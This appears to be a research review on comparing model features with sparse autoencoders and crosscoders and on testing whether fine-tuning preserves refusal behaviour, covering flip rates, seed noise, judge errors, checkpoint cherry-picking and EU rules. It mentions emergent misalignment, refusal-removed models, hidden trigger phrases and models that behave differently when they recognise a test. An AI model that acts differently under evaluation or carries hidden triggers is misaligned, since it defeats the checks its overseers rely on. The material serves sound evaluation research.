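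The gap is much larger when the dictionaries differ in size. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers. About 70% of the features in the 4,096-feature dictionaries had a one-to-one match in every larger dictionary. In the other direction, 4,096 features can match at most 3.1% of a dictionary of 131,072. One-to-one matching gives the same number of pairs in both directions, but the percentage matched still depends on the direction unless the dictionaries are the same size. Anyone claiming that "70% of features are shared" therefore needs to specify which dictionary the percentage refers to.

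Peng and colleagues also tried a stricter rule, which counts a pair only if neither feature has any other candidate above the threshold. It would find no matches in the worked example, but it barely changed the results for equal-sized dictionaries trained on different collections of text, which shared 26 to 59% of their features under ordinary one-to-one matching and 25 to 57% under the stricter rule.

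### Baselines from random features and other seeds

A threshold of 0.7 rules out chance matches in wide layers. The cosine of two random directions in d dimensions has a standard deviation of about 1/√d, which is 0.036 for the 768 dimensions of Pythia 160M. The best match among 32,768 random candidates would typically have a cosine of only about 0.15. But in a layer with 20 dimensions, nearly one random feature in five would have a match above 0.7 among 1,000 candidates. *PhysSAE* (2026), which studies small networks that solve equations from physics, therefore repeats its Hungarian matching on two random dictionaries of the same size.

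Random directions are a lenient baseline because real representations vary much more in some directions than in others, and any method fitted to those representations tends to find the high-variance directions. Peng and colleagues used a stricter baseline, the directions found by principal component analysis. Across different collections of text, these directions matched in at most 15% of cases, with a median of 1%, so common variance does not explain most of the SAE matches.

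Comparisons of a model before and after fine-tuning also need an upper reference, the share of features that two SAEs of the same unchanged model have in common. Paulo and Belrose's figure of 42% is one such reference, but the share was only 30% for SAEs with about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B. If separately seeded SAEs of an original model and its fine-tuned version shared 38% of their features, and two SAEs of the original shared 42%, nearly all of the missing matches would be due to the SAEs rather than fine-tuning.

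Training more SAEs does not quickly produce a complete list of features. Across nine SAEs trained on Pythia 160M with different seeds, about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight dictionaries. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and found one group of features that reappeared in almost every run and a smaller group that reappeared in almost none. The average feature reappeared in about 75% of runs. This is higher than Paulo and Belrose's figure, partly because Gerasimov and colleagues required only the decoder vectors to match.

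Two SAEs can capture the same information even when their individual features don't match. The unstable features in GPT-2 varied from seed to seed, but as a group they occupied nearly the same region of the representation each time. Different SAEs seem to describe that region with different sets of directions. Removing the unstable features also damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far less than removing a quarter as many stable ones.

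The amount of training data also affects reproducibility. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. For one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, the table gives the share of features for which encoder and decoder matching chose the same partner, and the share that also had cosines of at least 0.7.

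| Training tokens | Same partner | Same partner and cosines of at least 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% |

The middle column would make the dictionaries look much more alike than they are. In one moderately similar pair, one feature responded to medical topics, particularly cancer, and the other to mathematical expressions and code. One-to-one matching prevents features from sharing a partner but doesn't ensure that partners are similar. The SAEs trained on less data often reconstructed the model's representations almost as well as the reference did, so good reconstruction is not evidence that two dictionaries contain the same features.

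Two features with a high cosine similarity may still do different things. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends removing each feature of a matched pair in turn, then reporting both the number of pairs with high cosines and the number in which the two removals have the same effect on the output.

### False matches from a shared seed

Two SAEs that start from the same random weights can learn similar features for that reason alone. Paulo and Belrose warn about this in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs that all have the same seed. Another team matched features between neighbouring layers with these SAEs, and its success probably depended on the shared seed.

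The figures from Ghosh and colleagues may have the same problem. The paper gives three example pairs from another type of SAE, and in two of them the partners have the same position in both dictionaries (2782 and 1507). If the dictionaries had started from separate random weights, the positions would be unrelated and two such matches would be extremely unlikely. The dictionaries probably started from the same weights, so separately seeded ones might share even fewer features.

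A common seed may also explain high match rates in pruned models. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026, *How Pruning Reshapes Features*) compared language models before and after setting some of their weights to zero. When they removed 20% of the weights of Gemma 3 1B with a method called Wanda, 83.9% of features had a mutual match. Two SAEs trained on the same unpruned model with different seeds had mutual matches for only 2.7%. They describe one-way, mutual and greedy matching but give results only for mutual matching, so the study doesn't show whether the choice of matching rule matters more after pruning.

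The large gap between these rates suggests that seed effects are a likely explanation for Borobia and colleagues' results, although they argue the opposite. Dictionaries from two different models should not have more in common than two dictionaries from the same model, unless something else links them. The comparisons with pruned models all use seed 0, so the SAEs on both sides appear to have started from the same weights.

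The study's main finding, that rare features survive pruning better than frequent ones, has the same weakness. After magnitude pruning of 30% of the weights in Gemma 3, 76.0% of the rarest fifth of features had a match, compared with 14.6% of the most frequent fifth. But a feature that is seldom active changes little during SAE training, so the rare features may match because they stayed close to a common starting point. The pattern was reversed when Gerasimov and colleagues compared SAEs trained with different seeds, where stable features were active on 0.44% of tokens on average and unstable ones on 0.18%. Training the SAEs for the original and pruned models with different seeds would test whether the common starting point explains the result.

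### Crosscoders and the decoder-norm rule

A crosscoder avoids matching altogether. It is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once, with one shared set of features. For each text, both models have the same activations z, but every feature has one decoder vector for each model:

h_base ≈ b_base + Σ zⱼ dⱼ_base and h_chat ≈ b_chat + Σ zⱼ dⱼ_chat.

Here "base" is the original model and "chat" a version fine-tuned for conversation. If a feature is useful for reconstructing only the chat model, its base decoder vector should shrink towards zero. Lindsey and colleagues, who introduced crosscoders in 2024, therefore classified features by the lengths (norms) of the two vectors:

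Δ = ½ × [1 + (‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖) / max(‖d_chat‖, ‖d_base‖)].

In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) label a feature base-only if Δ is at most 0.1, shared if it is between 0.4 and 0.6, and chat-only if it is at least 0.9. A chat-only feature's base norm is therefore at most a fifth of its chat norm, while a shared feature's smaller norm is at least four fifths of its larger one. Features with other values of Δ get no label.

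Other studies use different cut-offs, which changes the percentage of features counted as shared even if the models stay the same. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) sets separate cut-offs for each crosscoder it trains. In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) count features between 0.3 and 0.7 as shared, so one norm can be as little as 60% of the other. They found that 18,940 features (82%) were shared and 4,136 were specific to one model.

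The rule also ignores the direction of the decoder vectors. When Chaudhari and colleagues used a standard crosscoder, many features labelled as shared had decoder vectors with a cosine near zero. They concluded that the crosscoder overestimated how much the models had in common. But they had trained the two models separately, so the models' coordinates were unrelated, and even a feature that both models had could have a cosine near zero. The cosine is more meaningful after fine-tuning because the new model starts with the old one's coordinates, so a shared feature with a low cosine has probably rotated.

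### Two errors that exaggerate difference

Minder and colleagues identified two ways a standard crosscoder can label a feature chat-only when the base model has it too. Both come from the L1 penalty, which keeps activations sparse by adding zⱼ(‖dⱼ_base‖ + ‖dⱼ_chat‖) to the loss for every active feature.

In complete shrinkage, the penalty reduces a weak base vector to zero. In a simplified case, a feature has an activation of 1 and a true strength of c in one model. Training sets the norm w to minimise (c − w)² + λw, where λ is the size of the penalty. The solution is w = c − λ/2, or zero if c is below λ/2. With λ = 0.6, a feature with strengths of 1 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model gets norms of 0.7 and 0, so the rule labels it chat-only.

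In latent decoupling, the crosscoder stores one shared concept as separate base-only and chat-only features. If the concept has a strength of 1 in both models, a single shared feature adds 1 + 1 = 2 to the sparsity penalty. A base-only feature and a chat-only feature together also add 1 + 1 = 2, so the penalty does not favor the shared version. Minder and colleagues found pairs of base-only and chat-only features with a cosine similarity of 1.

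Their check, latent scaling, tests how much of a supposedly chat-only feature is present in the base model. It finds the multiple β of the feature's chat contribution that best fits the base model's representations, minimising

Σ ‖β z(x) d_chat − h_base(x)‖², with the sum running over texts x.

It then does the same for the chat model and divides the base value by the chat value. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both. To tell the two errors apart, the researchers repeat the calculation on parts of the representation. If the feature appears in what the crosscoder failed to reconstruct for the base model, the cause is complete shrinkage. If it appears in the reconstruction, other features have taken its place, which is called latent decoupling.

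Minder and colleagues applied the check to a crosscoder trained on Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. The norm rule labelled 3,176 features chat-only, but most failed the check. Many had reconstruction ratios as high as those of shared features, which served as the baseline.

The remedy is to replace the L1 penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest activations across a batch of texts. BatchTopK does not directly penalize the norms, and splitting a shared concept into two features uses two of the limited number of activations instead of one. With BatchTopK, most chat-only features passed the check. Among the 3,176 features with the highest Δ, more were truly chat-specific than with the L1 penalty at every cut-off the researchers used.

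They also tested whether the labelled features cause chat behaviour. They added sets of features to the base model's representation, ran the chat model's remaining layers on the result, and measured the KL divergence from the resulting outputs to the real chat model's. Over the early tokens of each response, adding all the features reduced the divergence by 78%. With BatchTopK, the half of the 3,176 features with the highest Δ reduced it by 50%, and the other half by only 6%. With the L1 penalty, the higher half reduced it no more than the lower half did, but ranking the same features by latent scaling identified the important ones. This is good evidence that the norm rule works with BatchTopK but not with the L1 penalty, at least in the middle layer of a small model.

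BatchTopK does not remove every false difference. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that fine-tuning can rotate a feature's direction, and dictionary methods cannot yet distinguish a rotated feature from a new one. It recommends treating features that seem exclusive to one model as hypotheses. Some apparent differences between models can also come from training the dictionary, depending on its size. Lindsey and colleagues observed that exclusive features were active more often than shared ones. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), the same difference in frequency appeared in a toy model when a dictionary of 1,024 features had to represent 700 known factors, but disappeared with 4,096 features for 450 factors.

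### The opposite error

Crosscoders can also miss real differences. Training favours shared features because they help reconstruct both models, while an exclusive feature helps reconstruct only one. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, tested this with artificial data containing 2,048 known concepts, of which 102 belonged to only one of the two models. Every type of crosscoder in the test learned the exclusive concepts later than the shared ones.

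Jiralerspong and Bricken's alternative, the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder, divides the dictionary in advance into features for model A, features for model B and shared features. It fixes the decoder vectors of A's features at zero for B, and vice versa. In the artificial data, it recovered more of the concepts exclusive to one model than a standard crosscoder did, especially with small dictionaries, but it usually also produced more false positives. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this a good tradeoff for safety audits, where missing a difference is worse than checking a false one. They compared models with different architectures, such as Llama and Qwen, so their results don't directly show how well the design works on a fine-tuned model and its parent.

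The design also makes the share of exclusive features meaningless as a measure of how much the models differ. A crosscoder with 5% of its features reserved for single models would have 5% exclusive features even if both models were identical.

Small changes from fine-tuning are especially easy to miss, because rare features contribute little to the reconstruction. BatchTopK, the remedy for false differences, doesn't solve this problem. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) examined ten narrowly fine-tuned models, trained for example on false facts, a secret word or harmful advice. A method succeeded if it found a feature that the researchers could strengthen or weaken to change the trained behaviour. BatchTopK crosscoders succeeded for only four or five models (the paper gives both figures for one version), and a design with reserved shared features succeeded for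 six.

Delta-Crosscoder succeeded for all ten. It is also trained to predict the difference between the two models' representations using only the features not reserved as shared. The other methods' failures are false negatives, because a method that finds nothing has missed a difference, although Kassem and colleagues describe them as false positives.

A method built to find small differences might report some that don't exist, so the researchers also ran it on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. For every non-shared feature, one copy's norm made up between 0.492 and 0.506 of the two copies' combined norm, very close to the 0.5 expected for identical models. This is a useful null baseline, but a harder test would compare a model with a version fine-tuned on harmless text, where the representations differ but the behaviour of interest does not.

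### What a high share of shared features means

A few features can control an important behaviour. The dictionaries in *Delta-Crosscoder* had about 17,000 to 20,000 features. In the models trained on harmful advice, one feature controlled how often the model gave harmful answers and another controlled refusals. If only those two differed, about 99.99% of the features would still be shared.

A change in behaviour may not require any new feature. Strengthening the harmful-advice feature in the original model also made it give harmful answers, so the feature existed before fine-tuning, which seems to have made the model use it more. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that crosscoders cannot distinguish a new feature from an old one that has become active in different situations. Two models could have a perfect score for shared features and still use those features differently.

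The score also covers only what the dictionary captures. In the Gemma experiment, the part of the chat model's representation that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct accounted for at least as much of the difference in behaviour over full responses as the part it reconstructed.

Applying the original model's SAE directly to the new model avoids the need for matching. Borobia and colleagues did this with a public SAE for Gemma 3 1B, which left 1.1% of the variance unexplained in the original model and 2.4% after Wanda pruning had removed half of the weights. The two models are almost the same by this measure, but the pruned model could hardly predict text. Its perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, had risen from 64 to 34,020. With only 20% of the weights removed, 83.9% of features had a match, but perplexity had more than quadrupled to 286.

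A high share of matched features can support the narrower claim that the fine-tuned model still has most of the directions that the dictionary could find, at that layer and on those texts. It can do so if the dictionaries have different seeds and the share is close to the one for two dictionaries from the unchanged model. This is a good reason to expect that tools built on the old features, such as a monitor for harmful requests, may still work, though their developers would have to test them again. Only a test of the model's behaviour can show whether it still refuses those requests.

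## Checking that fine-tuning preserved safety behaviour

Suppose a developer gives the same 1,000 harmful prompts to a model and to its fine-tuned successor. Each model refuses 950 of them, so the refusal rate is 95% both times. The verdicts on individual prompts have changed more than that suggests:

| | New model refuses | New model complies |
|---|---|---|
| Old model refuses | 910 | 40 |
| Old model complies | 40 | 10 |

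The verdict changed on 80 prompts, or 8%. The new model would pass a non-inferiority test on refusal rate alone, even with a margin of 1.5 points, because the 40 lost refusals and 40 new ones cancel out. But lost and new refusals rarely matter equally. If the new model stops refusing requests for help with making a poison and starts refusing requests for song lyrics, it is more dangerous than the old one at the same refusal rate.

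The claim that fine-tuning preserved safety is directional, because it requires the new model to refuse the 950 prompts that the old model refused. Gains on the other 50 cannot make up for losses on these, and some gains also make the model less useful. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, found that a compressed Llama model complied with fewer jailbreak prompts, which are written to get around refusals. It also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so it had become more reluctant in general and no better at recognising harm.

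### Counting flips

Researchers first counted flips to find out what users lose when a developer updates a classifier. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defines a negative flip as a test item that the old model gets right and the new one gets wrong. The negative flip rate is the share of all test items that are negative flips. In the example, it is 4% if refusal counts as the right answer.

This rate cannot exceed the new model's error rate, so it looks small for any accurate model. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) therefore divides it by the new model's error rate. In the example, the new model complies with 50 harmful prompts, and 40 of these are negative flips, which the old model refused, so the result is 80%. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) extends the count of negative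 flips to security, where an update can lose resistance to attacks that the old model withstood.

For language models, most of this work concerns compression. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) traces this work back to "label loyalty", a 2021 measure of how often a compressed model gives the same answer as the original. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) showed that compressed models can keep almost the same accuracy even when many of their answers change, because about as many go from wrong to right as from right to wrong. Kaya's study applies the same paired comparison to safety tests.

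### Flips that happen by chance

A flip rate of 8% is not by itself evidence that fine-tuning changed anything. Kaya compared three chat models of 3 to 4 billion weights with 8-bit copies, whose predictions on ordinary text were almost identical to the originals'. The test used 562 harmful requests and gave the model the first eight tokens of a compliant reply to continue. Verdicts flipped on 3.0 to 10.1% of the requests, but the rate of harmful replies did not clearly change for any model. Many replies were close to the boundary between refusing and complying, so a tiny change in the weights could turn a refusal into compliance or the reverse.

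Kaya then tested 4-bit copies on the same requests and on 400 jailbreak prompts with no supplied opening. A positive change means more harmful replies.

| Model | Flips, 8-bit copy | Change in rate, 8-bit copy | Change, 4-bit copy, supplied opening | Change, 4-bit copy, jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 9.6% | +0.7 points | +6.2 points | −2.3 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 10.1% | −1.2 points | 0.0 points | −10.3 points |
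| Qwen3-4B | 3.0% | −1.2 points | −1.6 points | +3.8 points |

Only the +6.2 and −10.3 were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Someone who tested Qwen2.5 only on jailbreak prompts would have missed its loss. Pooling the three models would also have hidden it. Across all three, 138 verdicts changed towards harm and 112 away from it, a difference that chance could easily produce. These are compressed copies, and fine-tuning usually changes a model much more. Still, the 8-bit results show why a flip count needs a null baseline.

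The same model can respond differently to the same harmful prompt from one run to the next. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful prompts, running each prompt 20 times per model, once for each combination of four temperatures and five random seeds. For 18 to 28% of the prompts, depending on the model, the responses did not all fall into the same category (refusal, partial compliance or full compliance).

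That range exaggerates the problem for anyone comparing only two runs, because more runs are more likely to include a disagreement. If a model refuses a prompt 95% of the time, there is a 64% chance that 20 runs will not all agree, but only a 9.5% chance that two runs will differ. Larsen also reports how often a single reply matched the majority verdict, which is more directly useful. For Llama 3.1 8B, this was 98.7% of the time at a temperature of 0 and 90.3% at a temperature of 1.

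A second run can separate real losses from chance ones. The developer in the example could rerun the 40 lost prompts on both models with fresh sampling. If the losses were all due to chance, the two models should now comply with about the same number of prompts. If the new model complies with 30 and the old one with 5, most of the losses are real. At temperature zero, a repeat may return the same text, as it did in all of Kaya's repeat runs, so the developer would need to raise the temperature or reword the prompts.

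### The same fine-tuning with a different seed

Fine-tuning itself adds randomness. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on two collections of ordinary instructions and answers, Dolly and Alpaca, after removing all safety-related questions. They repeated each run with five random seeds and saved the model after each of five epochs (passes through the data). Including control runs, this gave 150 checkpoints. They tested each checkpoint on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe requests in 44 categories, and measured the share of requests it fulfilled.

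Fine-tuning on these datasets substantially raised the share of requests that the models fulfilled in every case, but by an unpredictable amount. In the most extreme case, Llama models fine-tuned on Dolly for four epochs fulfilled anywhere from 73% to 82% of the requests, even though only the seed and the randomness of the replies differed between them. A developer who compared two fine-tuning methods with one run each could easily mistake a gap of this size for an effect of the method.

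The higher temperature, 0.7, raised the average score of the Llama models but made no clear difference to the Mistral models. The ranges across seeds overlapped so much that a study with one seed might have missed the effect on the Llama models.

In control runs, Fraser and colleagues had Llama answer the questions in both collections, then fine-tuned it on its own answers. Its harmfulness rose only slightly, and after one epoch on its own Dolly answers it was lower than before fine-tuning. The loss of safety behaviour therefore seems to come more from the content or format of the new answers than from the process of fine-tuning. A model fine-tuned on its own answers is also a useful null baseline, because it has gone through the same procedure without learning much new.

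The spread between seeds is better established than the size of the loss. Fraser and colleagues describe both models as instruction-tuned, but their links lead to versions without instruction tuning, which may have refused few requests even before fine-tuning. The score also doesn't measure how harmful a reply is. SORRY-Bench's judge counted two models' replies to the same request for insults as fulfilling it, although a tool that rates toxicity from 0 to 1 gave one reply 0.04 and the other 0.90.

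### Benchmark, judge and capability

In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (June 2026), an overlapping team (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues) found that the choice of test determined whether a fine-tuned model appeared safer or less safe than the original. They fine-tuned two Llama and two Qwen models on five harmless data sets using LoRA, a low-compute method that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights fixed. They tried four settings for five epochs each. Their safety test combined 1,840 prompts from four benchmarks.

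The choice of benchmark could reverse the result. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on school mathematics problems substantially lowered its rate of harmful replies on SORRY-Bench but raised it on prompts from another benchmark, BeaverTails.

The choice of judge could also reverse the trend. Meta's Llama Guard 3 labels whether a reply is safe, while SORRY-Bench's judge labels whether it fulfils the request. As Llama-3.2-1B trained on Alpaca, its share of unsafe replies fell between the first and last epochs, but the share of requests it fulfilled rose. Both results can be true, because a model can answer an unsafe request in a harmless way. Someone who picked one judge after seeing the results could report either trend.

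Judges can also mistake incompetence for harm. Models fine-tuned on multiple-choice questions learned to answer in single letters, and some did so even when the prompt was a harmful request. Llama Guard labelled many of these meaningless replies unsafe. For the most accurate Qwen-8B checkpoint, the share of replies it labelled harmful rose from 6.8% to 35.8% after training on multiple-choice science questions. A judge that counts only fulfilled requests can make the opposite error, because a model that can no longer write instructions would look safe. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend measuring perplexity alongside safety to show when replies have stopped making sense.

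Kaya's judge made a different mistake. It labelled 21% of Qwen2.5's replies harmful, compared with 38% by human labels, mainly because it missed replies that began to comply but were cut off by the length limit. With human labels, the loss from 4-bit compression was 19.4 points instead of 6.2, although the 95% interval ran from 6.0 to 33.4. The equivalence result for Llama-3.2-3B also depended on the labels. With the judge's labels, the 90% interval was −3 to +3 points, inside Kaya's preregistered margin of 5. With human labels, it was −9.1 to +10.7, too wide to establish equivalence.

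### Picking the checkpoint afterwards

Each fine-tuning method in the June study produced 20 checkpoints per model and data set, and each checkpoint can be given eight scores, using four benchmarks and two judges. A developer who could choose freely among these 160 scores would be reporting a best-match score, inflated by the search.

Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest measured rate of harmful compliance can by itself hide a loss of safety. Suppose the old model complies with 6% of harmful requests and all 20 fine-tuned checkpoints comply with 7%, but measured rates vary around the true ones with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the lowest of the 20 measured rates averages about 5.1%, so the chosen checkpoint would look safer than the old model. Its expected rate on new prompts would still be 7%.

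Vishnubhotla and colleagues showed the effect with SafeLoRA, which adjusts the add-on after training to protect safety behaviour. The table shows Llama-3.1-8B before and after training on science questions.

| Checkpoint | Accuracy on the science questions | Harmful replies |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 48.1% | 5.1% |
| LoRA, most accurate | 74.1% | 3.6% |
| SafeLoRA, safest | 67.7% | 3.3% |
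| SafeLoRA, most accurate | 69.9% | 6.7% |

SafeLoRA made the model safer than it was before fine-tuning when the safest checkpoint was used, but less safe than both the original model and ordinary LoRA when the most accurate checkpoint was used. The comparison with the original model reversed in the same way in four of the 16 combinations of model and data set. Some checkpoints may really be safer, so choosing one is legitimate if the developer then releases that checkpoint. Reporting the safety of one checkpoint with the accuracy of another would describe a combination that no single checkpoint achieved.

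*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) reports one of its comparisons at the epoch with the highest safety score. That epoch's score is a fair estimate only if it is measured on prompts that weren't used to choose the epoch.

### Changes that refusal tests miss

Even a more careful refusal test covers only refusals. Fraser and colleagues cite experiments on emergent misalignment by Betley and colleagues (2025), who fine-tuned a language model to write insecure code and found that it also behaved badly on unrelated questions. A test of the model's code would have found the insecure code, and a refusal test would have covered harmful requests, but neither is designed to find bad answers to harmless questions.

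Tang and Yen's two Qwen variants complied with harmful requests about equally often, but in a test of AI agents, one avoided harm to people more than twice as often as the other. The difference also passed to student models trained on the variants' harmless answers, so a developer cannot rule out such a change by checking the training data for harmful content.

This kind of change is hard to anticipate because the affected behaviour can have little to do with the subject of the training. It was easy to measure once Tang and Yen had chosen a suitable test. For example, a developer who fine-tunes a model only on accounting data for use as an agent should still test how it weighs its goal against harm to people.

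Adding more kinds of test helps only if the developer does not average their scores. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) tested public fine-tunes of Llama-3.2-1B on 15 benchmarks in four groups: harmful requests, cyber misuse, excessive refusal, and general knowledge and reasoning. The table shows how many points each fine-tune lost relative to the instruction-tuned original, with gains as negative numbers.

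| Fine-tune | Harmful requests | Cyber misuse | Excessive refusal | General ability | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberXP_Agent | 2.0 | −16.2 | −10.3 | 9.9 | −3.7 |
| code-instruct | 3.1 | 2.1 | −12.6 | 12.4 | 1.2 |
| Instruct-v2-FC | 5.7 | −4.3 | 1.7 | 12.0 | 3.8 |
| Abliterated | 1.9 | −0.7 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.3 |

On average, CyberXP_Agent improved on the original, although it handled harmful requests less safely and lost almost ten points of general ability. The average change for code-instruct is close to zero because a large drop in excessive refusals offset losses in the other three groups.

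### "Similarly safe or safer" models in EU rules

European regulation already uses a claim of this kind. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the AI Act. The European Commission says the code's safety chapter concerns only the few companies that provide the most advanced models. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the EU's AI Office has been able to enforce the underlying obligations since 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later.

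The chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), lets developers do less for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The comparison is separate for each systemic risk, such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control, and has three conditions:

1. The developer does not reasonably foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause the harm.
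2. The new model's scores on relevant lightweight benchmarks are all no higher than the reference model's, "within a negligible margin of error". The developer may disregard small gains in capability that do not materially increase the risk.
3. The developer knows of no difference in design, capabilities, tendencies or safety measures that could foreseeably increase the risk materially, and has no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk is higher.

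The reference model must either have undergone the full risk assessment with an acceptable result or have been on the market before the chapter was published in July 2025. The developer must also have enough information about the model and no other reasonable grounds to consider its risks unacceptable.

A developer whose model qualifies may skip several things:

- evaluation by independent outside experts before release
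- free access for outside evaluators after release
- publication of a summary of the model's safety report
- the six-monthly update of that report, if the model qualifies for every identified risk.

These exemptions remove much of the outside scrutiny that could reveal a mistaken claim of similarity. The developer still has to justify the claim to the AI Office. The version of the chapter on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page also requires the developer to explain why it used no outside evaluators.

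Parts of this rule are well designed. It is directional, and every benchmark score must satisfy it, so a good result on one benchmark cannot make up for a bad result on another. A chain of small changes is also harder to hide than if each model were simply compared with the last, because a reference model needs its own full assessment unless it dates from before July 2025.

The benchmark condition fits a smaller model better than a fine-tuned one. In *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker explains the clause with three models that a company trains together. If the company shows that the largest is safe and gives the others similar safety measures, it has little more to do for them. Lower scores for the smaller models are reassuring because a less capable model can usually do less harm. Fine-tuning, however, can weaken refusals without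 changing capability, and a lower score on a refusal benchmark would mean a less safe model. The benchmark condition appears to be about capability, so a loss of refusals would have to fall under the third condition, which covers only differences the developer knows about or has reason to suspect.

The chapter doesn't specify a number of prompts, an error rate or a size for the "negligible" margin, but it does tell developers to allow for measurement error with "a sufficiently wide safety margin". The natural statistical reading is that uncertainty should count against the claim, as in a non-inferiority test, so finding no significant difference on a small benchmark should not be enough.

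The chapter's glossary defines fine-tuned versions as versions of the same model, but each comparison covers only one version. Showing that one fine-tuned version is similarly safe is therefore not evidence about the safety of the next version.

### A defensible check

A better check does not need new statistics. It needs decisions that the developer makes before seeing the results, and it could run as follows:

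1. Write down the prompts, their categories, the judge, the sampling settings and the equivalence margin for each category. Use separate prompts to choose the checkpoint.
2. Give both models every prompt several times, at the settings that users will have. Include direct requests, jailbreaks, harmless prompts that sound harmful, and tests of behaviour other than refusal.
3. Have people label a sample of the replies without knowing which model wrote them, including replies on which the judge gave the two models different verdicts.
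4. Report losses and gains separately, next to those between the old model and a copy that should behave the same, such as an 8-bit version. Run the lost prompts again.
5. Require the upper confidence bound on the net loss to be below the margin in every category, and report the worst category.
6. Put a model with known damage through the same procedure and confirm that it fails.

To show that one particular checkpoint is safe to release, the developer only has to sample its replies repeatedly. Showing that a fine-tuning method preserves safety also requires repeating the fine-tuning with several seeds, because the next user of the method will get a different model.

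Worst-category results need far more prompts than most benchmarks have. SORRY-Bench has ten per category, so one flip moves a category's score by 10 points. Suppose nothing has really changed, but each prompt has a 4% chance of a loss and a 4% chance of a gain, as in the opening example. There is then about an 85% chance that at least one of the 44 categories shows a net loss of 20 points or more. The worst observed category is the largest of many noisy losses, so it overstates the damage, just as a best match overstates similarity.

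Requiring every category to pass avoids this problem, because a category with few prompts fails for lack of evidence. It also needs no correction for multiple tests. If the true loss in any category is as large as the margin, the whole check has at most about a 5% chance of passing. However, safe models often fail too. With the same flip rates and a 3-point margin, about 550 prompts per category give an unchanged model an 80% chance of passing in one category, but only an 11% chance of passing in all ten. Raising that 11% to 80% takes about 1,190 prompts per category, or nearly 12,000 in total. Repeated runs reduce the number of prompts needed by averaging out chance flips.

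### Testing the test

Testing a model with known damage shows whether the check can detect a loss. In the study by Han and Takahashi, someone had deliberately removed refusals from the model called Abliterated, but it lost only 1.9 points on harmful requests, less than a model fine-tuned for programming. Either the removal barely worked or the tests barely detect it. Until the researchers know which, a 2-point loss in another model is not reassuring.

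SafeTune, the software that Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) present in *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*, can be used to make such controls. It includes fixed recipes for fine-tuning a model until its refusals weaken, and it records how far the average refusal rate over seven benchmarks has fallen. Seth, Sadhu and colleagues warn that a higher average does not prove that a model is safe, because it does not distinguish appropriate refusals from indiscriminate ones.

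The damage should be about as large as the margin, because almost any test can detect a model that has stopped refusing altogether. A developer can build such a control by taking the old model's replies, selecting a random 3% of the prompts it refused, and replacing its replies to those prompts with harmful ones from a damaged model. If the check passes this mixture more than about one time in twenty, it is too weak for a 3-point margin. This control tests the statistics and the judge, but not whether the prompts cover the right behaviour. To test that, the developer needs a model with a real change of the kind in question, such as Tang and Yen's harm-accepting variant.

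### Costs and blind spots

With 12,000 prompts, five replies to each and three models (old, new and damaged), the check requires about 180,000 replies, plus the judge's work. Larsen generated 70,080 for a study with one named author, so a company that sells a model could run the check, though perhaps a hobbyist who publishes a fine-tune could not. Human labelling takes longer. Kaya labelled 800 replies by hand and still got wide intervals.

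Repeating the fine-tuning is cheap for small models. Fraser and colleagues paid OpenAI $37.95 to fine-tune GPT-4o-mini once on Dolly and $17.42 on Alpaca, so five runs with different seeds would have cost about $190 and $87. Five full runs may be too expensive for a frontier model, in which case the developer can make claims only about the one checkpoint it tested.

Even a large test can miss rare behaviour. If a model gives no harmful reply to 3,000 independent prompts, its true rate of harmful replies could still be as high as 0.1%, or 1,000 in a million similar requests. Behaviour that depends on a trigger, such as a secret phrase in the prompt, is even harder to detect because the test may never contain the trigger. A model might also behave differently in use if it can distinguish the test from real requests, and adding more prompts of the same kind would not solve either problem.

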